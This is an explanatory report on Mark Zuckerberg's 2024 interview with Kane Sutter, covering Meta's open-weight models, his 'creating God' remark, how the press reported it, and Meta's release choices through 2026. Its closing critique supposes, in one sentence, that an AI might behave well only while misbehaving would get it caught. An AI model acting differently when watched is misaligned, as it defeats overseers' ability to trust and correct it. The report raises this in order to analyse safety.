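# Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 interview with Kane Sutter on open-source AI

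## What was the interview, and when did it take place?

On 27 June 2024 Kane Sutter, a video creator who works under the name Kallaway, published a YouTube interview of about 40 minutes with Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops its own AI. The two discussed Meta's plans for AI, a new tool for Instagram creators to make chatbots of themselves, and smart glasses. Zuckerberg argued that there will be many AIs rather than one, and said this was partly why he believes in open source, the practice of releasing software for others to use and change. Much of the press coverage focused on his side remark that some people in the industry seem to think they are "creating God".

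Sutter makes videos about technology and what Creator Lab (2023), a podcast he appeared on, called "cult brands". He previously worked as a consultant, according to Darren Lee, another podcast host. According to Sutter's own podcast site, he became a full-time creator in July 2023. By then he had more than 100 million views. His show, *Blueprint*, mostly covers the business of being a creator, including brand deals, TikTok and how to grow an audience.

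### The terms

Both men used some terms without explaining them. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the program on large amounts of text. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so outsiders can use it only through the developer's own products or a paid interface. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight.

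Llama is the family of open-weight models that Meta released from 2023 to 2025. *Llama 3.1-405B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of models, lists two Llama models from 2024 as open and the OpenAI and Anthropic models from the same months as closed. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), this openness lets developers train a Llama model further on their own data and run it on their own machines without sharing anything with Meta.

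Zuckerberg calls these models open source, but not everyone agrees, because strict definitions of the term also require a licence without restrictions on use, and some require information about the training data. LWN (2024), a news site for free-software developers, called Llama's open-source status "debatable at best" but acknowledged that Llama was more open than many alternatives.

Two products, Meta AI and AI Studio, came up repeatedly. Meta AI is the company's general assistant, which Meta's *Meet Your New Assistant* (2024) describes as free to use in the feeds, chats and search of its apps. AI Studio is a tool for making AI characters, which are chatbots with a persona. A creator AI is a character that stands in for a real creator and answers followers' messages. Meta launched AI Studio in 2023 to help businesses build chatbots, as ETCentric's *Meta Testing AI Chatbots for Instagram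 Created by Its Users* notes, and began testing it on Instagram in June 2024.

### The date

Marquette University's archive of Zuckerberg's public statements dates a clip of the interview, Kallaway and Zuckerberg (2024), *Zuckerberg Instagram repost from @kanekallaway with reels cip of interview about AI*, to 27 June 2024. Press reports followed the next day, including RTTNews' *Mark Zuckerberg Criticizes AI Competitors For Trying To "Create God* (2024) and Rella's *Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on Developing AI* (2024). Some accounts place the interview almost four weeks too late, at the release of Llama 3.1 in July.

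The conversation fits only the earlier date. Zuckerberg spoke of Llama 3, which Meta (2024) had released on 18 April, as the current model. He said that work on Llama 4 was starting and never mentioned Llama 3.1, which came out on 23 July. He also described AI Studio's first Instagram test, with about 50 creators and a small percentage of users, as happening that day, and guessed that the full release might come by the end of July or in August. Meta (2024) opened AI Studio to everyone in the United States on 29 July and named "Kane Kallaway" among the creators who already had their own AI.

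The four weeks make some difference to how his claims read. Zuckerberg told Sutter that Llama 3 was "pretty close to caught up" with the best models. Llama 3 scores 121 on Epoch AI's combined capability index, against 128 for OpenAI's model of May 2024 and 130 for Anthropic's of June, so "pretty close" was a little generous. The largest Llama 3.1 model scores 128, level with OpenAI's. Dating the interview to July would therefore wrongly suggest that Meta had already drawn level with OpenAI when he spoke.

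The mistake has two likely sources. The first is another interview with Zuckerberg, about Llama 3.1, which Rowan Cheung, who writes the AI newsletter The Rundown, published on the day the model came out. The two interviews share many themes, and in Cheung (2024), *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg also hopes for many AIs and not "one singular AI". Marquette's entry for the Cheung interview, Zuckerberg (2024), *Zuckerberg Threads repost with video about interview with Rowan Cheung*, is dated 23 July. Press coverage did little to distinguish the two interviews. Velasco's *Zuckerberg Dunks On Apple, Envisions Creators Making AI Clones In Candid Interview* is about the Cheung interview, but the second half of its headline would fit Sutter's equally well. The second likely source is the audio version Sutter released for podcast listeners, which is dated 12 July on Audible.

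### The text

The full written version, Coconote's *Meta's Roadmap and AI Strategy*, is a machine transcript with almost no punctuation and no speaker labels. Most of its errors are harmless, such as "Mark's meets" for Zuckerberg's cattle venture, Mark's Meats, but a few change the meaning. For example, it has "displays glasses" where Zuckerberg clearly meant glasses without a display. *Meta's Zuckerberg Reveals Info on New AR Smart Glasses and Neural Interface* (Greener, 2024) prints "display-less", but it contains errors too. In its version, Zuckerberg says that Meta would not be selling a prototype, "sadly". The transcript has "broadly" instead, which makes better sense and leaves room for a limited sale.

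The versions agree much better on AI. The quotations in Rella and RTTNews match the transcript apart from filler that the reporters cut. Some of that filler was hedging. For example, Rella omits "kind of" from the transcript's statement that AI should not be "kind of hoarded". The meaning is therefore reliable, but confirming the exact words would require the video.

### The forty minutes

Sutter's own chapter marks, in the Audible listing, show how the time divided.

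| Part of the conversation | Starts at | Length (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening clips | 0:00 | 1:00 |
| Meta's AI plan | 1:00 | 2:00 |
| Creators, social media trends, AI Studio | 3:00 | 15:02 |
| Artists' fears about AI | 18:02 | 2:42 |
| Open source | 20:44 | 2:11 |
| Smart glasses, wristband, phones | 22:55 | 9:25 |
| The next breakthrough product, Llama 4 | 32:20 | 5:08 |
| Building a brand from nothing | 37:28 | about 2:30 |

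Sutter began by asking for Meta's "game plan" in AI. Zuckerberg said that Google with Gemini and OpenAI with ChatGPT were each trying to build one main AI for everybody, whereas Meta would offer its own basic assistant and also let every creator, and eventually every small business, make an AI for themselves. He added that Meta wanted to have the leading models and to build "full general intelligence", meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do.

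The next quarter of an hour was about creators. Zuckerberg named two trends in social media, the shift from public feeds to private messages and the growth of short video. He presented creator AIs as a response to the first, since no creator has time to answer every fan. Sutter thought the tool would work well for factual questions, such as where a shirt came from, and said his parents, who run a golf course in Ohio, can't keep up with their Instagram messages either. He was less sure about questions of opinion, and asked whether an AI assistant might "dehumanize" the bond between creator and fan. Zuckerberg replied that Meta would label the AIs clearly and that making a good one would become something of an art form. They also discussed ideas for later features, including automatic dubbing into other languages and Sutter's suggestion of an agent that would interview 5% of his audience about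 their problems.

Sutter next asked about artists who fear that AI will take their work, including his own brother, a motion graphic designer. Zuckerberg replied that most people used to be farmers until technology freed them for other things, and that there will be more creative jobs in future for people who keep up with the tools. He then took "a step back" to discuss people in the industry who talk about building one true AI. He made his case for open source and his remark about God during this digression, though Sutter had not asked about either.

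According to the chapter marks, the open-source passage lasts a little over two minutes, about a twentieth of the interview. Zuckerberg's argument against a single AI starts somewhat earlier, in his answer about artists, so a generous count might reach a tenth. He uses the words "open source" three times in the entire transcript, but the idea of many AIs recurs from his first answer to one of his last, mostly as an argument for creator AIs, the product Meta was launching that day.

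The discussion of glasses and the wristband lasted more than four times as long as the discussion of open source. Zuckerberg said he had once believed that glasses would need full holograms before they could become people's main device, but progress in AI had changed his mind. He expected three products: glasses without a display, like the $300 Ray-Ban Metas that were then sold out in most styles; glasses with a small heads-up display; and an expensive version that fills the field of view with holograms. A wristband would pick up the nerve signals that the brain sends to the hand, so that the wearer could eventually type or control a cursor with hardly any visible movement. This technology came from CTRL Labs, which Meta had bought, as former CTRL Labs investor M.G. Siegler notes in *Talking His Own Facebook*. Zuckerberg expected people to keep their phones but leave them in their pockets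 more. Much of what he described has since appeared. Meta showed its holographic prototype, Orion, on 25 September 2024, as Hays reported in *Mark Zuckerberg unveils new Orion holographic smart glasses with a 'neural interface'* (2024), and Zuckerberg told the audience that the technical challenges of making it were "insane", according to Fortune (2024). A year later, Meta launched Ray-Ban glasses with an internal screen and a wristband controller, which The Rundown AI's *Exclusive interview* covered at the time.

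When Sutter asked what else might be a breakthrough on the scale of the first Google search, Zuckerberg mostly returned to the glasses and the wristband. He added that Llama 4 would handle more kinds of input than text and reason a little better, and that chatbots would turn into agents, which take a goal and go away to work on it. Sutter's last question was how he would build a brand from scratch, and Zuckerberg talked about raising cattle in Hawaii on beer and macadamia meal and about the importance of having a story.

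### A friendly setting

Sutter said on camera that he had used AI Studio before its launch. He agreed with Zuckerberg on nearly every major point. He called them both "Tech optimists", said that a world of many customised agents was "exactly where I think we're headed as well", and added after the open-source passage that he also disliked closed, single platforms. His two sceptical questions, about fans and artists, were on behalf of other people, and he accepted the answers. He did not ask how a company that wants to build general intelligence differs from the companies Zuckerberg had just mocked.

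Siegler, a technology writer, saw the interview as Zuckerberg "going direct", or reaching an audience without the press. He found Zuckerberg candid and knowledgeable, but still "talking his own book", or arguing for what suits his company. Both judgements seem fair. The format let Zuckerberg explain himself at length, so the interview is a good record of what he wanted people to believe about Meta's AI, but a poor basis for judging whether his claims were true.

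Safety was the interview's largest omission. Neither man mentioned any catastrophic risk, alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend), or misuse, such as what a criminal might do with a model that anyone can download and alter. The closest they came was Zuckerberg's remark that creators might want their AIs to be more cautious than they are themselves, but this was about manners. The only fear about AI in general that they discussed was the loss of creative jobs.

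Zuckerberg discussed these subjects in other interviews. The chapter list for *Mark Zuckerberg*, his long April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, gives more than sixteen minutes to the dangers of open source. The episode's summary mentions bioweapons and an intelligence explosion, in which AI could improve itself at a runaway pace. Cheung's July interview also lists safety in its title, *Mark Zuckerberg on Llama 3.1, Open Source, AI Agents, Safety, and more*. Sutter's audience of creators heard the argument for spreading AI widely without the main objection to it.

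## What did Zuckerberg mean by rivals "creating God", and how was it reported?

Zuckerberg's remark about God was one line in a longer argument that there will be many AIs rather than one. He made most of that argument in his answer about artists, where he again contrasted Meta with its rivals, as he had at the start.

According to Coconote's transcript, he said he was confused by a story some people in the industry push, that there will be "one true big AI that can do everything". He could see its appeal to someone in an AI lab who wants to feel their work is "super important", but he thought things rarely turn out that way. He said people don't use one app, follow one creator or buy everything from one business. They value diversity, in his view, and much of what makes life feel rich comes from experiencing different things. He concluded that many people would make many AIs, which brought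 him to open source.

He then called talk of "this one true AI" a "pretty big turnoff" and said it was almost as if these people "kind of think they're creating God or something". He added "that's not what we're doing" and went back to discussing creative jobs. When Sutter agreed, Zuckerberg called the one-AI view a "weird ideology" and compared AI with culture, which he said needs many people trying out different ideas rather than one group dictating everything to everyone else.

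Zuckerberg predicts that no single AI will win, and he would prefer that none did because he thinks the world would be poorer for it. His comparisons with apps, creators and businesses support the prediction, while his comparison with culture supports the preference. The preference is easy to share, since few people would want one company to decide what views every chatbot expresses. But one AI could win even if most people didn't want it to. His mockery of labs that say they are building the one true AI depends on the prediction, because they look foolish only if there can't be one.

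### Is AI like apps and shops?

Consumer markets often support variety, but one or a few companies dominate some of them. Google has handled roughly nine in ten web searches for most of the past fifteen years, although its rivals are free and easy to switch to.

Zuckerberg's own examples of variety also seem to depend on a few companies. People use many apps, but nearly all of their phones run software from Apple or Google. They follow many creators, but on a handful of platforms, and Meta owns two of the largest. Zuckerberg himself complains about Apple's control in Coconote's *Zuckaissance*, a transcript of his July 2024 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. He says it is "soul crushing" to build something good and then hear from Apple that Meta can't ship it.

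AI could develop in the same way, with many assistants and characters running on models from two or three companies. Under Meta's plan for creators, every character would run on Llama. "Many AIs" can mean many characters, many models or many independent developers, and Zuckerberg moved between these meanings without saying so. If every chatbot ran on one company's model, people could still choose among many personalities, but that company would control the technology.

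A very capable AI may also not resemble an app at all. People have many apps because each does a different job, and a system that could do most mental work would remove that reason for variety. People might still want several AIs, perhaps because they prefer different personalities or don't trust one company with everything. But Zuckerberg's comparison assumes that AI will behave like earlier consumer products, which the people he was mocking deny. Some of them expect AI to speed up its own improvement, in which case the leader might pull further ahead of everyone else. Zuckerberg didn't discuss this possibility with Sutter, though by August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he was writing of "the singular superintelligence we fear".

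Siegler agreed with the prediction but gave a different reason, which seems stronger. He thought AI companies were catching up with one another faster than before, so any lead would probably be "fleeting". This reason doesn't depend on people's taste for variety. He made one large exception, for companies running out of money or pulling back from the race.

Near the end of the interview, Zuckerberg conceded that the present looked more like the world he disliked. He said a lot of people experience AI through "the one main AI that a handful of companies has built". He expected creator and business AIs to start changing that.

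### Whom did he mean?

Zuckerberg didn't name any rivals when he made the remark. The best clue is that he introduced the subject as something he and Sutter had been "talking about earlier", which points to ChatGPT and Gemini, and so to OpenAI and Google. The description doesn't quite fit those companies, though, because each already has its own main assistant, and neither has to believe that the other will disappear.

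Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to hear your talk about an AI 'God'* (2024) suggested that Zuckerberg was aiming at AI workers who liken artificial general intelligence to a deity. Its example was an unnamed worker who had told Vanity Fair the previous September, "We're creating God." It also mentioned OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as someone who doesn't talk about God but is pursuing a single superintelligence.

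The timing makes Sutskever a plausible target. Hetzner (2024) reported that he had announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, on 19 June, eight days before Sutter published the interview. Quartz quotes his announcement, which promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Zuckerberg's complaint about a company building a "central single product" sounds rather like an answer to this. But Zuckerberg had reasons to criticise OpenAI and Google anyway, and nothing in the interview ties the remark to Sutskever.

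Others had already made the comparison with religion. Business Insider quoted Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, as saying that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that as an atheist he didn't believe in AGI. It dated the quotation to the previous year, but Fortune (2024) reported it on 12 April 2024, less than three months before Zuckerberg's interview. Business Insider also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who attributed much of the excitement about AGI to "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". Mistral released open-weight models and Anthropic kept its models closed, so the comparison came from both sides of the argument over openness. Mensch's position was more consistent than Zuckerberg's, because Mensch mocked the goal of AGI and said he didn't believe in it, whereas Zuckerberg was pursuing it.

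In July Zuckerberg repeated the remark and was more specific about its target. When Chang asked whether he wanted many Gods instead of one, he said he didn't think AIs would be Gods. But an organisation that thinks it will create "this one super intelligence" seemed to him like people trying to create a God, which he found wrong and "very unappealing". The description fits Sutskever's company well, though it could also fit OpenAI.

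This interview is easy to confuse with Rowan Cheung's because the interviewers have similar surnames and both interviews came out alongside Llama 3.1. The transcript includes a wakesurfing lesson with Zuckerberg and his wife, which matches the description of Chang's programme in Bloomberg's *The AI Era of Mark Zuckerberg*. ChainCatcher's *Zuckerberg's In-Depth Interview* (2024) reports that Bloomberg released the interview as Meta launched the model.

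The excerpts Cheung published contain the same prediction without the religious comparison. Zuckerberg told him that there would eventually be hundreds of millions or billions of AI agents, probably more than there are people, and that every business would have one just as it now has an email address. He also gave a political reason for wanting this, saying that if only a few companies build AI and benefit from it, there will eventually be a backlash. That argument is more serious than the one about apps, because it would still apply even if people were happy with a single assistant.

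### A straw man, and a contradiction

Siegler read the remark as partly a straw man and partly a swipe at companies whose stated goal is AGI, most obviously OpenAI. He also pointed out that the argument suited Meta, but added that this didn't make Zuckerberg wrong.

The straw man charge has some support from inside the industry. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026) describes "building God" as a running joke at parties in the San Francisco area and writes that nobody she has met means it literally. Balwit is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, so she has an interest in making AI researchers sound reasonable, and the worker in Vanity Fair may have been serious. Zuckerberg, however, said "almost as if" and didn't accuse anyone of literally believing they were creating God. His claim that rivals expect only one AI is weaker, because a company can try to build a system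 that does everything and still expect others to build one too.

Siegler also objected that Zuckerberg had contradicted himself. In January 2024, Zuckerberg had told the journalist Alex Heath that Meta needed "to build for general intelligence" to make the products it wanted. Siegler guessed that this was why Zuckerberg avoided the term with Sutter, but Zuckerberg named "full general intelligence" as Meta's aim in his first answer to Sutter. The correction strengthens Siegler's objection, because Zuckerberg announced the goal and ridiculed people who talk much like him within the same twenty minutes.

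Zuckerberg told Sutter that people in AI labs like the idea of one true AI because it makes them feel important. But in the January interview, he had told Heath it was worth making Meta's own goal public because many of the best researchers want "to work on the more ambitious problems". Apparently he was recruiting researchers by appealing to the same wish to feel important that he later made fun of.

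Even so, general intelligence is compatible with there being many AIs, because "general" describes how much one system can do, not how many systems there are or who shapes them. A company could train one very capable model and let other people turn it into millions of different AIs, which is roughly what Zuckerberg proposed to do with Llama. He also told Chang that intelligence is "multi-variate" and that no single number measures it, which gives this view some further support. If he is right, one AI might be better at reading people's emotions and another at mathematics, and neither would be the best overall.

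Zuckerberg had told Heath that breadth was the important thing about general intelligence, but a broad enough system is hard to distinguish from the AI "that can do everything". After the Chang interview, Siegler, in *Riding Llamas and Wakeboards*, was still unsure how to reconcile the pursuit of AGI with the claim that no one AI would rule them all.

The compatible version also greatly weakens Zuckerberg's criticism. If one general model with many customised versions counts as many AIs, OpenAI could say that it was building many AIs too, since it had let users make their own versions of ChatGPT since November 2023. Meta's model differed in being open-weight, so Zuckerberg's disagreement with OpenAI was mainly about who controls the model rather than how many AIs there are.

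### The coverage

Some reporters kept to what Zuckerberg had said. Business Insider wrote that he was criticising people chasing a God-like "one true AI", and Rella wrote that he preferred businesses and creators making their own AIs to "one big overarching model".

Other outlets reported the interview as an attack on closed models. The headline of ITPro's *‘I find it a pretty big turnoff’* continues "Why Mark Zuckerberg thinks closed source AI competitors are harming the industry", and the article opens the same way. The Blaze also described him as criticising closed platforms. But Sutter was the one who used the word "closed", when he agreed with Zuckerberg's remark about God. Zuckerberg went along with it, but his own answer was about the value of many people trying different things.

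ITPro's reading has some basis, since Zuckerberg had just said that no one company should hoard AI. But objecting to a single AI is different from objecting to closed AI. Fifty closed AIs from fifty companies would satisfy his objection to one true AI, but one open-weight model that everybody used in the same form would not. The "closed" reading also simplified the story to Meta against its rivals and obscured the fact that Meta shared the goal of general intelligence.

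Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, made the worst mistake. Its opening sentence says Zuckerberg predicted that there will be "just one AI", the opposite of what he said, though the article later correctly reports his wish for many. Mezha most likely dropped a "not", as the article is a summary of TechCrunch's report and contains other slips, including a reference to Meta smartphones that cost about $300. Mezha also suggested that Zuckerberg was resentful because Apple had declined to put Meta's AI into its devices, but this was a guess, as he never mentioned Apple to Sutter.

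TechCrunch's quotations, as Siegler reproduces them, are accurate but out of order. The remark about God comes first, and the comparison with apps, creators and businesses follows as if to explain it. In the interview, Zuckerberg made the comparison first, and the remark about God was a joke that arose from it.

Business Insider, ITPro and Mezha all left out the question about artists, so their readers couldn't tell that Zuckerberg had raised the idea of one true AI himself, while reassuring people about their jobs. They also left out his comparison with culture and his admission that many people still used one main AI from a handful of companies. The most serious omission was the phrase "full general intelligence", without which readers could easily have taken Zuckerberg for an AGI sceptic like Mensch.

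The quotation reappeared in August 2025 in a feature by AP (2025), the American news agency, on the increasingly religious language people use about AI. The text TribLive carried fairly describes Zuckerberg as one of the doubters, a chief executive who hasn't "been converted" but wants the technology anyway.

AP's accompanying list of quotations, which The Independent published as *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, is more misleading. It introduces the quotations as examples of "key players" talking about AI in religious terms, and places Zuckerberg's alongside predictions about superhuman machines and the end of disease. Both AP pieces start the quotation at "When people in the tech industry", omitting his opening words about a "pretty big turnoff", and stop before "that's not what we're doing". These cuts keep the joke but remove both places where he said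 outright that he disagreed.

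## Why did he say Meta releases its models openly, and has it kept doing so?

The one reason Zuckerberg gave Sutter for releasing models openly was that it would help bring about many different AIs. In Coconote's transcript, he says AI shouldn't be "hoarded" by one company to build its own central product. He said anyone who thinks the best future has many AIs should want to "get it out there in all these ways". Meta would do this by giving creators and users tools to make their own AIs, and by releasing the model itself so that other companies could build different things and people could "hack on it themselves".

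Wanting many AIs to exist is a clear reason to offer the tools for making them, but it doesn't justify releasing the model as easily, because companies can also build products on a closed model through a paid interface. By June 2024, many were doing this with OpenAI's models. AI Studio, the product Zuckerberg was promoting, didn't need open weights either. Sutter could have made the same AI of himself if Meta had kept Llama's weights private, because the AI ran on Meta's own platform.

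Open weights also give developers control. A developer who rents a closed model depends on its owner, who can raise the price, withdraw the model or forbid a use. A developer who has downloaded the weights can keep running and changing the model even if its maker loses interest. So open weights are necessary for control of AI products to be spread among many developers, though not for the products themselves to vary. Zuckerberg's complaint about hoarding suggests a concern with control, but his examples of apps, creators and shops were all about consumers having a choice.

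This control also has a limit, because developers who rely on Llama can keep the models they have but need Meta to go on releasing better ones. In his April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Zuckerberg said that companies around the world had built on Llama 2, but he thought they could improve a released model only so far before they needed the next generation.

### What he told Dwarkesh Patel

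Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, drew out several reasons that Zuckerberg never mentioned to Sutter. One of them connects his concern about control to releasing models openly. Zuckerberg complained that Apple and Google can tell Meta which features it may launch on phones, and he feared that a few companies with closed models would likewise be "able to tell you what you can build". That alone is a reason for Meta to build its own model, but not to give it away. He added, however, that other developers don't want those companies giving them orders either.

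He also expected openness to save Meta money. He cited the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. The industry standardised on them, suppliers produced more of the parts, and prices fell, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars. He hoped outside developers would similarly find cheaper ways to run Llama. Meta planned to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, perhaps more than a hundred billion, so even a 10% improvement would be worth billions.

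When Patel asked whether he would release a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He pointed out that Meta gives away infrastructure but not products such as Instagram's code. If the model itself became more of the product, he said, releasing it would be a "trickier" decision because Meta would be "commoditizing" itself. He didn't think AI had reached that point. His answer to Patel presented open release as a business decision that Meta might reverse, rather than as part of the "pretty deep worldview" he described to Sutter.

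Zuckerberg also spoke more openly to Patel about the risks. He said he hadn't committed to releasing everything, and that he would hold back a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible. The decision would depend on whether Meta could mitigate the harm, but he found it hard to say in advance what would rule out a release. Patel objected that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety training by training it further. Zuckerberg conceded this, but said that one institution having a much stronger AI than everyone else might be just as dangerous.

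He used computer security as an example. He said someone who knew about security holes a year or two before everyone else could break into almost any system, and a very capable AI might find such holes by itself. Open-source software helps because many people can find its flaws, and banks, hospitals and governments can all install the same fixes. He thought widely available AI would protect the world in a similar way.

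This is a decent argument about software, but it applies only partly to open weights. A software fix reaches people when they update their systems, but if Meta discovered that a released model could help someone make a pathogen, it couldn't recall the copies. When Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons weren't like hacking, Zuckerberg said, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He suggested keeping some knowledge out of a model's training, but conceded that a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody had an AI to counter theirs.

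### The licence

Some critics doubted that Meta's models were open source. ITPro's report on the Sutter interview repeated an April objection from Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, that Llama 3 was "not truly, 100% open source" because companies had to cooperate with Meta once they reached a certain level of commercial success. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITPro that Meta had built in limits because it didn't want its core competitors to benefit.

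The limit depends on users rather than sales. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the Llama 3 licence requires a company to get a separate agreement from Meta if it and its affiliates have more than 700 million monthly active users. In the later Llama 3.2 licence, Meta counts users as of the model's release date, so a start-up that grew past the limit afterwards would keep its rights to that version.

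Zuckerberg told Patel that the limit was aimed at cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. He was willing to let them use Llama but wanted a share of the revenue if they resold it. But the clause covers any use by a company of that size, including in its own apps, so Chandrasekaran's explanation fits the wording better. Very few companies have 700 million users, so the clause does little to reduce the number of different AIs. It matters more to whether Meta should call the model open source, and Brock was right about that.

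Another restriction conflicted more directly with what Zuckerberg told Sutter about wanting other people to make different AIs. The Llama 3 licence barred everyone, including small developers, from using the model's output to improve a competing language model. Meta dropped this rule with Llama 3.1, the month after the interview. By August 2026, in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg was defending distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

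### From Llama to Muse

Meta continued to release its main models openly for about a year after the Llama 3 launch, ending with Llama 4 in April 2025. Zuckerberg became more guarded in *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta letter dated 30 July 2025. He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but he cited new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This caution was consistent with what he had told Patel, but the Sutter interview gave no reason to expect it.

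Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. Fortune (2026) noted that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's own products. On the day of its release, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads the lab that built it, also spoke of "plans to open-source future versions", The Decoder reported.

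| Model | Released | Open weights? | Terms or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Yes | Llama licence, with the 700-million-user limit |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | No | Meta's products; private preview for selected developers |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | No | Paid interface |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | No | Meta's developer interface |
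| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Yes | Muse Model License |

According to Quartz (2026), Meta first charged businesses for one of its models in July 2026, when it began selling developers access to Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg said the price was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. This resembled the situation he had described to Patel, in which the model becomes the product and giving it away makes less business sense. Meta had also become one of the companies that control access to a closed model.

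Commercial reasons seem to explain Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private better than safety does. Six months later, Meta published the weights of a newer version of the same model, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had thought the original too dangerous to release. Zuckerberg had told Patel that investors struggled to understand open source, and compared them to Romans who could imagine peace only as a rest between wars. He said they assumed open source was just "the temporary time between which you're making things proprietary", an assumption that looked more reasonable after Muse Spark.

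But Meta returned to open releases. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that with the new lab up and running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". Muse Glimmer came out the same month. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. Its Apache 2.0 licence is a standard open-source licence with no limit on the size of the user's company, so Brock's objection to Llama 3 wouldn't apply.

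Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta's *News for Developers* lists the same total. The model is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it, which gives a small company or a wealthy hobbyist control that a paid interface can't. The licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", under which "many developers" can use the model for free. Others presumably must pay or negotiate. Meta's announcement calls the model open-weight, a more accurate term than the one Zuckerberg used with Sutter.

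Meta also tested Muse Spark Open against a written safety framework and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. In 2024, Patel had asked Zuckerberg for written limits of this kind. Zuckerberg called the request fair but said he was more focused on everyday harms such as fraud and violence. The framework is an improvement, though Meta runs the tests itself.

Three days before it published these weights, Meta had introduced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable. Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports that Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This is the largest change since the interview. In April 2024, Meta gave developers the same Llama 3 that powered its own assistant, but by October 2026 it was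 keeping its best models closed and releasing a weaker one.

Meta had good commercial reasons to release something. When Muse Glimmer came out, the technology analysis firm Constellation Research argued that the cost of running AI had surged and that businesses wanted control of their models. Kitson suggests that Meta also wanted to benefit from the European Union's AI Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. That exemption may help explain Glimmer, but it explains Muse Spark Open less well, because that model is much more powerful and has commercial restrictions.

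Zuckerberg also wanted the United States to lead in open models, and Meta has made some progress toward that goal. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He estimates that the week's releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He writes that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

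In June 2024, Zuckerberg told Sutter that Llama 3 had nearly caught up with the best models. More than two years later, Meta still trailed the leaders in open models, and Lambert describes the best American open models as "behind but relevant". Meta claims state-of-the-art results for its closed Muse Wonder models on personal and professional tasks for agents. This is Meta's own claim and covers one kind of work, so it doesn't establish that the company had caught up overall.

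### From many products to many superintelligences

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg also changed his argument for having many AIs. He had told Sutter that people value variety and that many AIs would make better products, but in the essay he argues that having many AIs is what will keep people safe.

Zuckerberg argues that because people's values conflict, any single superintelligence would have to favour some values over others and so couldn't be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence" and that making one system safe is the wrong goal. He thinks safety should come from a balance of power, in which many people and businesses have superintelligent agents that pursue different goals and check one another. He had already made part of this argument to Patel, when he worried about one institution having the strongest AI,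 but by 2026 it was central to his case.

He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, he says, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into nearly anything, but if everyone had one, they could all secure their systems.

The premise about values is true, but it doesn't fully support Zuckerberg's conclusion. A government can't satisfy everyone's values either, yet people with opposed values can still accept one that treats them fairly and leaves them alone in most matters. A single superintelligence might be dangerous for other reasons, such as being hard to correct, but disagreement about values doesn't show that it must be malign. The lawyer example also depends on a judge and a set of rules that both sides obey.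 If everyone had a superintelligent weapons designer, the result might be less fair and much more violent.

Biology is the hardest case for him, as it was with Patel. He recommends humility because there are few precedents, and proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster development of cures. He says Meta and others should adjust if "harmful examples" begin to emerge, but if the first example were an engineered pandemic, it could kill a very large number of people before anyone adjusted.

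A deeper problem is that the balance of power works only if each agent serves its owner, since agents that nobody controls wouldn't give people any power. Zuckerberg replies that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so once billions of people are using and scrutinising them, companies will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This confuses trust with trustworthiness. People often rely on products whose faults appear only later, and an AI might behave well as long as misbehaving would get it caught. Many agents might also share the same fault if they ran on the same model. Zuckerberg says having several leading labs whose models have different values would help. That would reduce the risk of a shared fault, but it wouldn't show that any of the models was under control.

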